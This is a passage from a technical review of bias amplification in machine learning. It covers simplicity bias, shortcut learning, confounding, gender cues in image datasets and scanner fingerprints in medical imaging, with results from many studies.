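Leino and colleagues call the best classifier's overshoot unavoidable because any change that removes it makes the predictions less accurate. At two standard deviations, removing it lowers accuracy by 0.3 percentage points, which many developers would accept. The loss rises to more than six points when the evidence is weak. The claim also assumes that the inputs are fixed, but clearer photographs would increase $D$ and shrink the overshoot without reducing accuracy.

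### Networks that behave as if they drew at random

Real networks do not always exaggerate a correlation, even though they output their most likely answer. Nakkiran and Bansal (2020), in *Distributional Generalization*, trained a network to classify small photographs as animals or objects after mislabelling 30% of the cats as objects. The most accurate response to these data is to call every cat an animal, because 70% of the cats have that label. The trained network classified roughly 30% of new cats as objects, as it would have if it had drawn each cat's label at random in the training proportions.

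Nakkiran and Bansal found the same behaviour in several kinds of model, provided that training had continued until the model reproduced every training label. The simplest such model, which copies the label of the most similar training picture, gives an intuition for why. If 30% of the cats in the training set have the label "object", about 30% of new cats will most closely resemble one of those and get the same label. They proved the result for this copying model, but it remains a conjecture for neural networks. The result applies only to groups that the model could learn to recognise. When they stopped training early, the network no longer reproduced the 30%.

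Jia and colleagues suspected that overfitting (fitting the training examples too closely) was a cause of amplification on imSitu. This is compatible with the previous finding, though the two seem to conflict. As their model overfitted, its probabilities moved closer to 0 and 1. Such probabilities are already close to yes-or-no answers, so their average can contain part of the excess that would otherwise appear only after the cut to yes or no.

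The difference between the two kinds of model grows if a model's predictions become the next model's training data. Taori and Hashimoto simulated this by repeatedly retraining models on data in which 80% of the new labels came from the previous model. An image classifier that behaved like a random sampler started with 50% dogs in its data, and the share of dogs in its predictions rose by only 0.8 points over 90 rounds. However, for activities in which about 70% of the people were women, the imSitu model predicted women 90% of the time at the start and 97% after 16 rounds.

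### Excess that better training can remove

Some amplification does not make predictions more accurate. Leino and colleagues traced one form of it to features that only weakly predict the label. The best classifier gives each of these features a small weight, but a model trained on too few examples by *stochastic gradient descent*, the standard training procedure, gives them too much. If most of them point towards the same answer, the excess weights add up and the model predicts that answer too often.

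To show this, they generated data in which both classes were equally common, so that the best classifier would have no overshoot. Each class had one strong feature, and all the weak features pointed towards the first class. Averaged over 100 training runs, the tilt towards that class grew with the number of weak features and shrank as the training set grew from 100 to 1,000 examples. With 256 weak features, the tilt appeared only once those features were noisy enough. With 1,000 weak features, the model predicted the first class about 24 points too often.

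The training procedure was at least partly responsible for the tilt. Another type of linear classifier, the support vector machine, had the same tilt when trained by stochastic gradient descent but little when trained by a different method.

Their more effective remedy keeps the features with the most influence for and against the label and sets the weights of the rest to zero. A search chooses how many to keep, so as to minimise the tilt without reducing accuracy on the training data. They tried it on a network that predicts whether annotators had called a face "attractive" in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The over-prediction fell from 7.7 points to 0.2, while accuracy rose slightly, from 79.6% to 79.9%. (The paper gives the reduction as 95% in one place and about 98% in another. The rounded figures imply 97%.)

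The CelebA result is good evidence that this excess was avoidable, because removing it did not reduce accuracy. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because the search minimised the tilt directly and could have succeeded whatever the cause. The network's features were also almost evenly split, with 50.2% pointing towards "attractive". On the synthetic data, where weak features were certainly the cause, the same remedy reduced the tilt only from 24.1 points to 23.6. A standard penalty on large weights reduced it to 5.7, but accuracy fell from 74.9% to 71.4%.

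### From classes to groups

The CelebA figure also combines women and men. Leino and colleagues compared how often the network predicted "attractive" with how often the label occurred across all the photographs. If the network over-predicted the label by 7.7 points for both women and men, the gap between them would not change, and neither co-occurrence measure designed to compare rates within groups would show amplification.

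The unavoidable part extends to groups when we apply the formula to each one, as in the painting example. The avoidable part extends to groups only if the overweighted features are more common in one group's photographs. Makeup might be such a feature for "attractive", but the experiments do not test this.

In *When majority rules, minority loses*, Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025) studied training data with a large majority group and a small minority. They proved that a model fitted to the majority alone can have nearly the same adjustable values as a model fitted to both groups, so training slows sharply before it has learned what is particular to the minority. In an image experiment with a minority of about 3%, the two models' values differed by only 0.6%, but getting from the first to the second took 469 more passes through the data.

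Longer training is not always better, though. In *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024) analysed linear models with a penalty on large weights and found that stopping training early, or choosing the right penalty, can reduce amplification. They define amplification differently, as a gap in test error between groups that is wider under one shared model than under a separate model for each group. Neither theory predicts how far a model will exaggerate the association between a label and a group, and Bachoc and colleagues consider a general theory of bias amplification largely an open problem.

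## How learning favours the cues that are easiest to pick up

Two networks trained on the same photographs can amplify a bias by different amounts. The optimal-classifier argument cannot explain this, because it concerns the best possible predictions, not how a network arrives at its own. Training changes a network's adjustable values in small steps, each roughly in the direction that reduces the error fastest. Cues that are easy to extract from the image therefore affect the predictions first. If a person's group is easier to see than the label, and the two are correlated in the data, relying on the group is a quick way to reduce the error.

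Researchers call the tendency to learn simple rules before complicated ones *simplicity bias*. It often helps, because simple rules tend to hold for new data too. It does harm when the simple rule uses a *spurious feature*, one that predicts the label in the training data without being part of what the label means.

### Easy cues come first

In *Learning from Failure*, Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) coloured handwritten digits so that colour and digit matched in 99% of the training images. They trained a network to read the digits and tested it on images in which colour and digit were unrelated. It was right 50% of the time, compared with 96% for a network trained without the correlation. When they instead trained a network to name the colour, with the digit as the misleading cue, accuracy stayed at almost 100%. The correlation was just as strong, but the network did not rely on the digit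 because the colour was easier to learn.

The order of learning was also visible during training. When colour was the misleading cue, the network's error on images that fitted the colour pattern soon fell to almost zero. Its error on the exceptions rose before it began to fall.

A network may never learn to use more than the easiest cue. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, counted a feature as simpler if the line separating the two answers needed fewer straight pieces. On their synthetic data, networks used only the simplest feature and ignored more complex ones that predicted the label equally well. They did this even when noise made the simplest feature less accurate than the complex ones.

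In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) separate how reliably a feature predicts the label from how easily a network can extract it, which they call its *availability*. They compared each network with the optimal classifier for the same data, so their score measures only how much the network relies on an easy feature beyond what good prediction justifies. Networks could rely more on a feature that was right 85% of the time than on one that was right 90% of the time if the first had a much larger scale in the input. Deeper networks did this more. In pictures of a coloured circle and a coloured square, a network relied too heavily on the larger shape even when its colour predicted the label less reliably. This may partly explain why attribute-to-label amplification on COCO rose with the size of the person in the photograph.

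It is less clear that networks favour cues because they are simple. *Position* (2026), a review of research on how networks learn, cites evidence that they pick up differences between averages before more complex patterns. It also notes that networks may instead prefer patterns that occur unusually often, which happen to be simple in most data. According to *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025), the preference for simplicity depends on design choices, above all on the activation functions (the formulas each unit in a network applies to its input).

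### Inverted photographs as artificial groups

This explanation is hard to test on photographs of people, because nobody can adjust how visible gender is or how strongly it is associated with cooking. Hall and colleagues therefore created artificial groups that they could control. They took several collections of small images, one of clothing and the others of animals, vehicles and other things, and randomly chose half of the categories to label "positive". They then divided the images into two groups by inverting some of them, so that they looked like photographic negatives. Networks can easily tell inverted images from normal ones, with 100% accuracy on the clothing images and 96% on CIFAR-100, the collection used in most of the experiments.

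Hall and colleagues set the dataset bias with a number $\epsilon$ between 0 and ½, inverting positive images at a rate of $½-\epsilon$ and negative images at a rate of $½+\epsilon$. With $\epsilon=0.3$, 80% of the uninverted images are positive but only 20% of the inverted ones are, a gap of 60 percentage points. A network that relied only on inversion would be right 80% of the time. It would classify every uninverted image as positive and every inverted image as negative, widening the gap to 100 points in its predictions and scoring 0.20 on the directional measure.

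They trained at least 20 networks per setting, with a different random choice of positive categories each time, and averaged the results. Amplification generally grew with $\epsilon$ until the dataset bias was close to its maximum, then fell, mostly because the score can't exceed $½-\epsilon$. On CIFAR-100 the score turned negative at $\epsilon=½$, probably because the networks failed to recognise some of the inversions. The score was zero at $\epsilon=0$, but this is weak evidence that no gap appeared, since the directional measure can miss a new gap when the data are balanced.

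### Model size and weight decay

Hall and colleagues varied the capacity of their networks by changing the number of layers (from 8 to 110), the number of channels in the first layer (from 4 to 64), and, over a wide range, the weight decay (stronger decay leaves a network less free to fit the data). In all three cases, amplification was lowest at an intermediate capacity and rose on either side of it.

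Hall and colleagues conjecture that simplicity bias explains the left arm of the V, because a small network has to rely on features that are easy to extract, and inversion is one. They also conjecture that a large network, which can extract the features of both label and group, can use the group to become more confident in its predictions and so reduce its training error further.

Accuracy, by contrast, kept rising with depth and width over the whole range. It was highest at a weight decay of $1.9\times10^{-4}$, while amplification was lowest at $5.2\times10^{-4}$, nearly three times as much. A developer who wants the least amplification would therefore constrain the network somewhat more than one who wants the fewest errors. Finding the setting with the least amplification requires knowing each image's group in the tuning data, and many developers do not have this information or do not want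 to collect it.

### Training data and overconfidence

To test how the amount of data affects amplification, Hall and colleagues trained networks on between 10% and 100% of the CIFAR-100 training set, with more passes over the smaller sets so that every network had the same number of updates. More data always made the networks more accurate, but amplification was highest at an intermediate size. They suggest that a network with very little data learns accidental patterns in its few examples and misses the association between label and group, so it has no association to amplify.

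Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, give a more general account of why data should help beyond some point. They treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels. A description has two parts: the rule itself, which takes $L$ bits to write down, and the corrections needed where the rule predicts poorly, which take $D$ extra bits per example on average. With $N$ examples the total to minimise is

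$$L+N\cdot D.$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rule based on colour takes 100 bits and leaves 0.5 extra bits per example, while a rule based on shape takes 1,100 bits and leaves 0.3. The shape rule costs 1,000 bits more to write down and saves 0.2 bits per example, so it becomes the shorter description only above

$$N=\frac{1100-100}{0.5-0.3}=5000$$

examples. Below that number, the best compressor uses colour.

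The same trade-off can make more data harmful. If a complex but unreliable cue predicts the training labels even better than shape does, then with enough examples the model will come to rely on that cue despite its complexity. In the experiments, this cue was a set of arbitrary watermarks. More data should therefore reduce reliance on a protected attribute if that attribute is the easy cue, and could increase it if the attribute is informative but hard to detect.

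Jia and colleagues' work on imSitu suggested that overconfidence contributes to amplification, but Hall and colleagues found only a weak relation. Hall's group measured overconfidence as the average difference between a network's confidence and its accuracy. As they enlarged the networks, overconfidence rose, while amplification fell at first and then rose. As they shrank the training set, overconfidence rose steadily, but amplification rose at first and then fell. Developers therefore can't use overconfidence as a stand-in for amplification.

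### Amplification during training

The clearest evidence for simplicity bias comes from following the same networks during training. With $\epsilon=0.3$, amplification was by far the strongest early on. The networks quickly became accurate on images whose label matched the majority of their group, while accuracy on the other images started very low and climbed slowly. Amplification declined as the networks learned to recognise the objects themselves. It rose slightly near the end, after Hall and colleagues reduced the size of the training steps.

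They then swapped the roles, much as Nam and colleagues had done, so that the network had to predict whether an image was inverted, and the object in it determined the group. If networks learn easy cues first, they should now learn the label before the group, and early training should weaken the association. The networks did dampen the bias early on, but this effect had largely disappeared by the end of training.

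In a final experiment they controlled the relative difficulty directly, by blending two photographs into one:

$$I=\eta\,I_{\text{group}}+(1-\eta)\,I_{\text{label}}.$$

One photograph, for example of a bird, determined the group, and the other, for example of an aeroplane, determined the label. At $\eta=0$ only the aeroplane is visible, and at $\eta=1$ only the bird is. The networks dampened the bias when the group image was faint. The bias amplification score rose once the group image was the more visible of the two, and became positive at higher values of $\eta$.

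The blending experiment shows that relative visibility matters, but it is limited evidence about learning because optimal classifiers would produce much the same pattern. At $\eta=1$ the group is the only evidence about the label, so the most accurate yes-or-no predictions would separate the groups completely. At $\eta=0$ the group is not visible, so the network's errors shrink the gap. By contrast, the early peak must come from the order in which the networks learn, because the images do not change during training.

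All of these experiments used two groups, yes-or-no labels and small images. Hall and colleagues also point out that developers usually can't control how hard a group or a label is to recognise. Even measuring that difficulty may require a model that predicts a sensitive attribute, which many developers would rather not build.

### Accuracy gaps that widen in joint training

Simplicity bias can also hurt a group when no association between group and label exists. Bell and Sagun (2023), in *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, compare a model trained on two groups together with a pair of models trained on one group each. If the accuracy gap between the groups is wider under joint training, they call this *difficulty amplification*. Write $\text{acc}_\alpha(M)$ for the accuracy of model $M$ on group $\alpha$, with $M_\alpha$ and $M_\beta$ for the separate models and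 $M_{\text{joint}}$ for the shared one:

$$\tilde d=\text{acc}_\alpha(M_\alpha)-\text{acc}_\beta(M_\beta),\qquad d=\text{acc}_\alpha(M_{\text{joint}})-\text{acc}_\beta(M_{\text{joint}}),\qquad k=\frac{d}{\tilde d}$$

If the separate models reach 95% and 85% while the joint model reaches 94% and 80%, the gap grows from 10 to 14 percentage points and $k=1.4$. A value of $k=1$ means joint training leaves the gap unchanged.

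Because this ratio compares accuracies, it is a different quantity from bias amplification as measured by co-occurrence.

Bell and Sagun built their test from CIFAR-100. Telling flowers from aquatic mammals was easy for their network, but telling medium-sized mammals from carnivores was hard. They combined two such tasks into one and treated each as a group, with equally many images and equally common labels. Across 30 combinations, ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image classifier, had $k=1.19\pm0.12$. LeNet, a much simpler network, had $k=0.84\pm0.04$. The lower $k$ doesn't necessarily make LeNet the fairer choice, because it was inaccurate overall and may simply have done badly on both groups.

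A joint task that puts flowers and medium-sized mammals under one label is artificial, and this may itself make learning harder. The more convincing test used FairFace, a collection of face photographs annotated with perceived race and age. Bell and Sagun gave every race group the same number of images and the same distribution of ages. A ResNet-18 trained to estimate age was least accurate on faces annotated as black, and the accuracy gaps between this group and all but one of the others were wider than expected from separate training. For faces annotated as white, the gaps were narrower than expected. Adding images of the disadvantaged group reduced its gaps. Showing the existing images twice as often also reduced them, but by less.

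Developers will find it difficult to predict which group will be harder to learn. When Bell and Sagun ranked pairs of CIFAR-100 categories by difficulty, the ranking varied between models, and the distance between the categories' average images explained only about 6% of the variation in one comparison. They conclude that developers have to audit the trained model as well as its data.

Their results on model size and weight decay differ from those of Hall and colleagues. Widening the ResNet-18 lowered $k$ towards 1, with no upturn, and weight decay had almost no effect. The two studies agree about training time, since $k$ peaked at about 1.2 early in training and then settled slightly above 1.

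### A theory for linear models

Subramonian and colleagues derive formulas for the same ratio, with squared error in place of accuracy. They assume a linear model with a penalty on large weights, and normally distributed features whose spread differs between groups. Each group also has its own true rule relating features to labels and its own level of label noise. To represent model size, they replace the original features with random combinations of them, and count each combination as one parameter. The formulas hold in the limit where the numbers of examples, features and parameters all grow without bound in fixed proportions.

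The theory predicts that $k$ can exceed 1 even with balanced groups and no spurious feature, and simulations matched the formulas closely. It also predicts how $k$ changes with model size, based on the known fact that the test error of such models can spike when they have about as many parameters as training examples. With two equal groups, each separate model sees half of the data, so its error spikes at half the size at which the joint model's does. If there are more features than examples, $k$ dips at that smaller size because the separate models' gap is large there. It then peaks at the size where the joint model's error spikes, and stays above 1 for still larger models. In this theory, the effect of model size on amplification therefore depends on the number of examples and features.

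In a linear model, strong regularisation (here, a large penalty on large weights) has roughly the same effect as stopping training early, and either one keeps the ratio close to 1. As the penalty weakens or training continues, the ratio rises in models with more parameters than examples and falls in models with fewer. When the numbers of parameters and examples are close, the ratio first falls and then rises, so an intermediate penalty or stopping point is best.

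For large models the theory therefore favours early stopping, but in experiments by Hall and by Bell and Sagun, the early stages of training were the worst. This is probably partly because the theory leaves out much of simplicity bias. Hermann and colleagues found little excess reliance on easy features in linear models. They also proved, under simplifying assumptions, that this excess reliance is absent from linear two-layer networks but present in comparable nonlinear ones. Subramonian and colleagues themselves warn that some mechanisms may differ in nonlinear networks. The experiments are therefore a better guide than the theory to when to stop training a real network.

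The theory did correctly predict the result of one experiment on a nonlinear network. Subramonian and colleagues coloured handwritten digits red or green at random, then mislabelled 5% of the red digits and 25% of the green ones. The noisy labels hurt the model trained only on green digits, while the model trained on both colours could learn the same shapes from the more accurately labelled red ones. Joint training narrowed the gap between the two colours.

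### Tests on larger models

Later studies have tested parts of this picture on much larger models, mostly with other measures of bias. The broadest is by Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*. They compared 194 models that match images with text, ranging from 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters. One test asked for hair colour in CelebA, where blond men are rare. Another asked for the type of a car in composed pictures in which both the background and a second object could mislead. The score on these two tests was the accuracy on the group where a model did worst. The table gives rank correlations between a model's score and its size or the size of its training set:

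| | General recognition | Hair colour (one misleading cue) | Car type (two misleading cues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Size of training set | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

When only model size varied, the larger model scored worse on hair colour in 16 of 26 comparisons. On car type, larger models scored 4.2 points lower on average, but the individual results split almost evenly between gains and losses. Increasing model size therefore looks like an unreliable remedy, though the evidence that it makes the problem worse is weak.

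One breakdown of accuracy fits simplicity bias well. Model size had a correlation of 0.52 with accuracy on cars whose surroundings matched their type, but only 0.16 with accuracy on cars where both contextual cues conflicted with it. For training-set size, the correlations were 0.53 and 0.54. Larger models seem to have improved mainly at using context, whereas more data also helped on cars whose context was misleading.

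Other studies report similar results for model size but less certain ones for data. *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (2025) also studies models that match images with text. It finds that the choice of training dataset affects social bias, while neither the number of parameters nor the amount of data reliably does. *Penalizing Length* (2025) tested whether small models that grade translations confuse length with quality because they lack capacity. For translations out of English, three versions of increasing size favoured the shorter translation 51.6%, 53.8% and 54.7% of the time, so added capacity did not reduce the preference.

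The V-shaped curve has not reappeared consistently. *Edu-MMBias* (2026) tested image-and-text models on educational cases and found that bias fell steadily with size in the LLaVA family. In the Qwen3-VL family, bias followed an inverted V, rising to a peak at 8 billion parameters and falling by 32 billion. The families also differ in how their developers trained them to behave, which may matter more than size.

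Bias amplification may depend on a network's depth rather than its number of parameters. *Deeper Diffusion Models Amplify Bias* (2025) trained image generators on unequal mixtures of the digits 6 and 9. A small, shallow generator roughly reproduced the mixture, while deeper ones exaggerated the imbalance. A shallow generator with almost as many parameters as a deep one also roughly reproduced the mixture. This agrees with Hermann and colleagues' finding that deeper networks rely more on easy cues, although they studied classifiers.

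Language models also pick up accidental cues. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) examined Tülu 3, a model with public training data. About 250 of its training examples correct questions with a false premise, such as when James Watt invented the airplane. The model learned from these examples to reject true premises in questions with the same wording. For example, it denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. When Murray and colleagues trained models with fewer of these examples, or added questions with true premises, the false denials became less frequent.

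Longer training reduced this kind of skew in Hall's networks, but it does not always do so. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) tracks the language model OLMo 3 through the stages that follow its initial training on general text. When asked to write about a person of unstated gender, the model became more likely with each stage to make that person a woman. The examples used in the first stage contained 7.7% more female than male words, but according to the paper, this surplus is too small to explain the shift.

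## How confounding ties labels to groups

A model's tendency to use easy cues leads it to rely on gender only if gender, or something correlated with it, helps predict the label. Some of the reasons it helps come from the world, and others come from how people collected the data. Researchers often call all of these reasons "confounding", which has a strict meaning and a looser one.

### Two meanings of "confounder"

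Strictly, a confounder is a common cause of two things. *DISCO* (Kavak, Wolf and Wachinger, 2025) gives the example of age in models that predict conditions such as Alzheimer's disease. Age changes how the brain looks on a scan and also raises the risk of the disease. These changes therefore predict Alzheimer's even though the disease did not cause them.

In the looser sense common in machine learning, a confounder is any attribute that varies with the label in the training data, so that the data don't show which of the two the model should learn. Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the Dataset Bias Problem from a Statistical Perspective*, describe a collection of faces in which most men have black hair and most women have blond hair. A network trained to predict gender from these faces may learn hair colour instead. In their diagram, hair colour is the confounder, and their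 method treats the correlation the same way whatever produced it.

The strict and loose senses of "confounder" can refer to different things in the same example. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) discusses photographs of landbirds and waterbirds, where waterbirds mostly appear in front of water. A bird's characteristics determine both where it lives and which kind of bird it is, so they are the confounder in the strict sense, and a classifier should use them. In the loose sense, the confounder is the water, which a classifier should ignore.

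The loose sense does describe a real problem for the learner. If every waterbird in the training data were on water, the rules "has a waterbird's body" and "is on water" would fit the labels equally well, and more photographs of the same kind would not help the learner choose between them. Kavak and colleagues point out that every method for removing such a bias needs some exceptions in the data, however rare, such as waterbirds on land.

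### Four kinds of link

The strict sense is more useful for deciding what a model should ignore, because it separates confounders from other links between group and label. In the diagrams below, an arrow means "influences", $A$ is the protected attribute and $T$ is the label:

| | Diagram | Example | What the model should ignore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounder | $A\leftarrow C\rightarrow T$ | A small child at home makes it likelier that someone is cooking and that the adult in the photograph is a woman | Usually the child, who is not part of what "cooking" means |
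| Proxy | $A\rightarrow P$ | Long hair reveals gender but has no effect on cooking | Long hair, if gender should not count |
| Mediator | $A\rightarrow M\rightarrow T$ | Parents teach more girls than boys to cook, so more women cook as adults | Depends on whether the mediator is a fair basis for the prediction |
| Selection effect | $A\rightarrow S\leftarrow T$ | A website chooses photographs partly by gender and partly by activity | The resulting association, which does not exist outside the website |

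A proxy lets the model detect the group, so an association between group and label can affect the predictions even though the proxy does not explain that association. Deleting a column marked "gender" from the data therefore does little to prevent this when the photograph still shows the person's hair.

Selection effects can link two things that are unrelated in the world, which makes them easy to overlook. Suppose half of women and half of men are cooking at any moment. If a website keeps a photograph of someone only when that person is a woman or is cooking, half of the women on the site will be cooking, but all of the men will be. Hospitals can have the same effect on medical data, because they admit people for different reasons. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) argues that a person's group almost always influences whether that person ends up in a dataset, so some selection of this kind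 is normal.

Kavak and colleagues think that a developer rarely needs to know which kind of link is present. Their rule covers all of them:

$$\hat T\perp B\mid T$$

Here $\hat T$ is the prediction and $B$ stands for every variable that should not matter. Among people with the same true label, the prediction should be unrelated to $B$. If $B$ is gender, the model must recognise cooking equally often in women and men who are cooking, and wrongly predict it equally often in women and men who are not.

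Such a model cannot amplify the gap between women and men, because equal error rates in both groups never widen a gap. (A model that always gives the same answer also satisfies the rule, so a developer has to demand accuracy as well.)

Jones, Castro and colleagues (2023) take nearly the opposite view in *No Fair Lunch*, arguing that different sources of dataset bias can look identical in the data and still need different remedies. The disagreement is partly about where causal knowledge enters. Kavak's rule applies only once someone has decided which variables belong in $B$, and Kavak and colleagues leave out mediators that carry reliable information about the label. They also concede that an unrecorded confounder can leave a model biased.

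### A child in the kitchen

Unrecorded features may explain why models can amplify bias even when label and gender are balanced, which is what Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) reported in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*. They suggested that photographs contain many features that go with gender but have no label, and gave the example of children in pictures of cooking. The numbers here are invented to show how this could work:

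| | Photographs | With a child | Without a child |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women cooking | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Men cooking | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| Women not cooking | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| Men not cooking | 100 | 10 | 90 |

Half of the women and half of the men are cooking, so gender alone doesn't help predict the label. The presence of a child does help, because 100 of the 150 photographs with a child show cooking (67%), compared with 100 of the 250 without one (40%). A model that predicts "cooking" for photographs with a child and "not cooking" for the rest labels 250 of the 400 photographs correctly (62.5%), compared with 50% for guessing.

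But a child appears with 100 of the 200 women and only 50 of the 200 men. The model therefore predicts cooking for 50% of the women and 25% of the men, a gap of 25 percentage points where the labels have none. The women's rate is correct only because the model misses 40 women who are cooking and wrongly labels 40 others as cooking. Among the men, it misses 60 who are cooking and wrongly labels only 10 others.

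Much of this gap comes from converting the model's predictions to yes or no. If the model instead output a 67% probability of cooking for photographs with a child and 40% for those without, the average would be 53.3% for women and 46.7% for men, a gap of less than 7 points. A model that also took gender into account could remove the rest. Among photographs with a child, 60% of the women and 80% of the men are cooking, and without a child, 40% of both groups are. If the model used these four figures as its probabilities, the average would be exactly 50% for each group.

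In this example, preventing the model from using gender would make its probabilities less accurate for both groups. But using gender would not change its yes-or-no answers, because in both groups cooking is more likely than not when there is a child and less likely than not when there isn't, so the 25-point gap would remain.

The mechanism needs a feature that predicts the label and is also more common with one group. Balancing the label against gender removes neither property. A developer could have annotators label the children and then balance those too, but another unlabelled feature could take their place. *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness* (Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues, 2024) reproduces this problem on a small scale with handwritten digits, where a second, unbalanced mark in the images was enough to make balancing fail.

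Wang and colleagues suggested the child as a possible explanation but did not test it directly. Its plausibility depends on how many features in ordinary photographs correlate with gender.

### Gender cues in ordinary photographs

Many visual features in image datasets seem to be correlated with gender. In *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets*, Meister, Zhao and colleagues (2023) trained networks to tell photographs of women from photographs of men in COCO and OpenImages, two widely used image collections. They trained and tested each network on photographs altered in a different way, with the person, the background or most of the detail hidden. If a network still did better than chance, something left in the photographs must have been correlated with gender.

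They measured success by *AUC*, the chance that a classifier ranks a random photograph from one group above a random photograph from the other. Guessing gives 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%. (This is not the same as accuracy, the share of photographs that a classifier gets right.)

| What the classifier could use | AUC on COCO | AUC on OpenImages |
|---|---|---|
| The whole photograph | 93.4% | 81.2% |
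| The person, on a black background | 92.7% | – |
| The background, with the person's exact outline filled in | 79.6% | – |
| A list of the annotated objects | 75.4% | 63.3% |
| Only the person's silhouette | 74.8% | – |
| The background, with a rectangle over the person | 70.8% | 63.1% |
| The positions of 17 points on the body | 64.8% | – |
| The photograph shrunk to 7 by 7 pixels | 59.2% | 63.9% |
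| The average red, green and blue of the photograph | 58.0% | 59.1% |

A classifier given only the average colour of each picture, as three numbers, predicted gender better than chance in both collections. Meister and colleagues think this is because many photographs of men show grassy sports fields, while many photographs of women are close-ups, generally of people with lighter skin. Women also fill more of the picture in COCO, 18% on average compared with 13% for men, and the poses that the classifier most strongly associated with men were smaller and more active.

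Hiding the person leaves a lot of information about gender in the picture, which may explain why Wang and Russakovsky's network on COCO still exaggerated links between objects and gender after they masked the people. Some of these cues appear in more than one dataset. A network trained on COCO photographs with a rectangle over the person reached 60.7% on OpenImages photographs masked the same way.

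The weakest of these cues would separate the groups only slightly on their own. If the classifier's scores followed bell curves of equal width in both groups, an AUC of 58% would put the two averages about 0.3 standard deviations apart, compared with 2.1 for the whole photograph. But a network can combine many weak cues. A simple classifier given only the presence or absence of 10 randomly chosen COCO objects had an AUC of 58.0%, and with 30 objects it reached 66.8%.

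The objects support Wang and colleagues' hypothesis less strongly than the backgrounds and colours do, because objects such as skateboards and handbags are themselves labelled in COCO. Their association with gender is the ordinary dataset bias that balancing is meant to remove. A grassy field or a close-up is not one of the object labels, so it is a better match for the example of the child in the kitchen.

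Meister and colleagues showed that unlabelled features correlate with gender, but they did not test whether the same features predict particular labels or whether a model trained on those labels uses them. They do not claim that these cues are necessarily harmful. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) similarly notes that being able to read the hospital, scanner or demographic group from a model's internal values does not show that the model relies on that attribute. To show reliance, researchers have to change the association between the attribute and the labels in the training data and see whether the predictions change.

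### Two scanners of the same model

In *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026) studied photoacoustic scans of 295 people. Photoacoustic imaging sends laser pulses into tissue and records the sound waves that come back. About half of the people had peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that supply the legs. A hospital had examined each person with one of two scanners of the same model.

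Small differences between the scanners, such as broken sensors and patterns of electrical noise, left traces in the images. Bender and colleagues corrected the faults they knew about, but a network could still identify the scanner with an AUC of 100%. Recognising the disease was much harder, with an AUC of about 77%. Simplicity bias implies that a network should rely more on the scanner than on signs of disease whenever the scanner helps predict the label.

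To test this, they drew training sets of 96 people. Every set had equal numbers of people from the two scanners, and half of the people in it were ill. They varied only how strongly illness was correlated with one scanner. In one version, 75% of the people from one scanner and 25% of those from the other were ill, the same split as between women and men in the painting example.

A network trained on data that linked illness to one scanner tended to predict illness for that scanner and health for the other. It did well on test data with the same or a stronger link, but got worse as the link weakened or reversed. The bias was visible even when the disease rates in the training data differed by only 25 percentage points (62.5% and 37.5%). When every ill person came from the same scanner, the predictions depended only on the scanner. Networks trained without any link showed no notable difference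 between the scanners, although their early layers still contained traces of the scanner.

The scanner confounded the diagnosis only in a loose sense. Strictly speaking, the link was a selection effect, because the scanner did not make anyone ill and the researchers created the association by choosing whom to include. In the full collection, the disease rates for the two scanners were similar, at 55% and 49%. The study is therefore good evidence that the association changes what a network learns, but it does not show how often such associations arise in practice. The scanners were also slightly different versions of the same scanner model, and the test set contained only 64 people.

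Associations of similar strength also occur without anyone arranging them. Pritha, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Auditing Liver Fibrosis Staging under Scanner Shift*, used a public set of liver examinations in which 38% of the people on one scanner had cirrhosis, compared with 61% on another. Their results also show that a failure that looks like confounding, as if the model had learned to recognise scanners, can have another cause. One of their models detected cirrhosis on a third scanner with an AUC of 0.726 when its training data included that scanner, and 0.171 when they did not. When they traced the drop, they found that their software had cut out an empty region instead of the liver in 115 of the 460 examinations.

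Adding data from a hospital can make a model worse on that hospital's patients. Kheiri, Rahnamayan and Makrehchi (2026), in *Deceptive bias measurement in deep learning*, trained networks to distinguish two types of lung cancer in tissue images from several centres. In one test, a network that had seen no images from a particular centre misclassified 10% of its cases of one type. After they added that centre's images of the other type, the error rate rose to 57%, averaged over five runs. The centre's visual style now appeared with only one diagnosis in the training data. With the two types swapped, the error rate rose only from 63% to 70%.

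Newer networks also have this problem. According to *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026), nothing discourages a classifier built on a modern pretrained image encoder from using a feature that is detectable in the image and correlates with the diagnosis.

Scanners are unusually easy to identify, but patient groups vary more in how easily they can be identified. In *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025), Jones and Glocker measured how well networks could predict a patient's sex, age or race from medical images. The AUC ranged from 0.64 for sex in retinal photographs to 0.99 for sex in chest X-rays. They then biased the data by marking 25% of the ill people in one group as healthy, and trained disease classifiers on the altered labels.

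Accuracy fell significantly only where the AUC for predicting the group was above 0.9. The proposed explanation is that a network that cannot distinguish the groups has to learn one rule for everyone, so the correct labels in one group mostly outweigh the false labels in the other. A network that can distinguish them can learn a separate rule for the mislabeled group and reproduce its missed diagnoses.

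### When the cue is legitimate

It is fairly clear that a model should ignore a child or a scanner. Deciding whether it should ignore a feature is harder when the feature is a good reason for the prediction but is also more common in one group.

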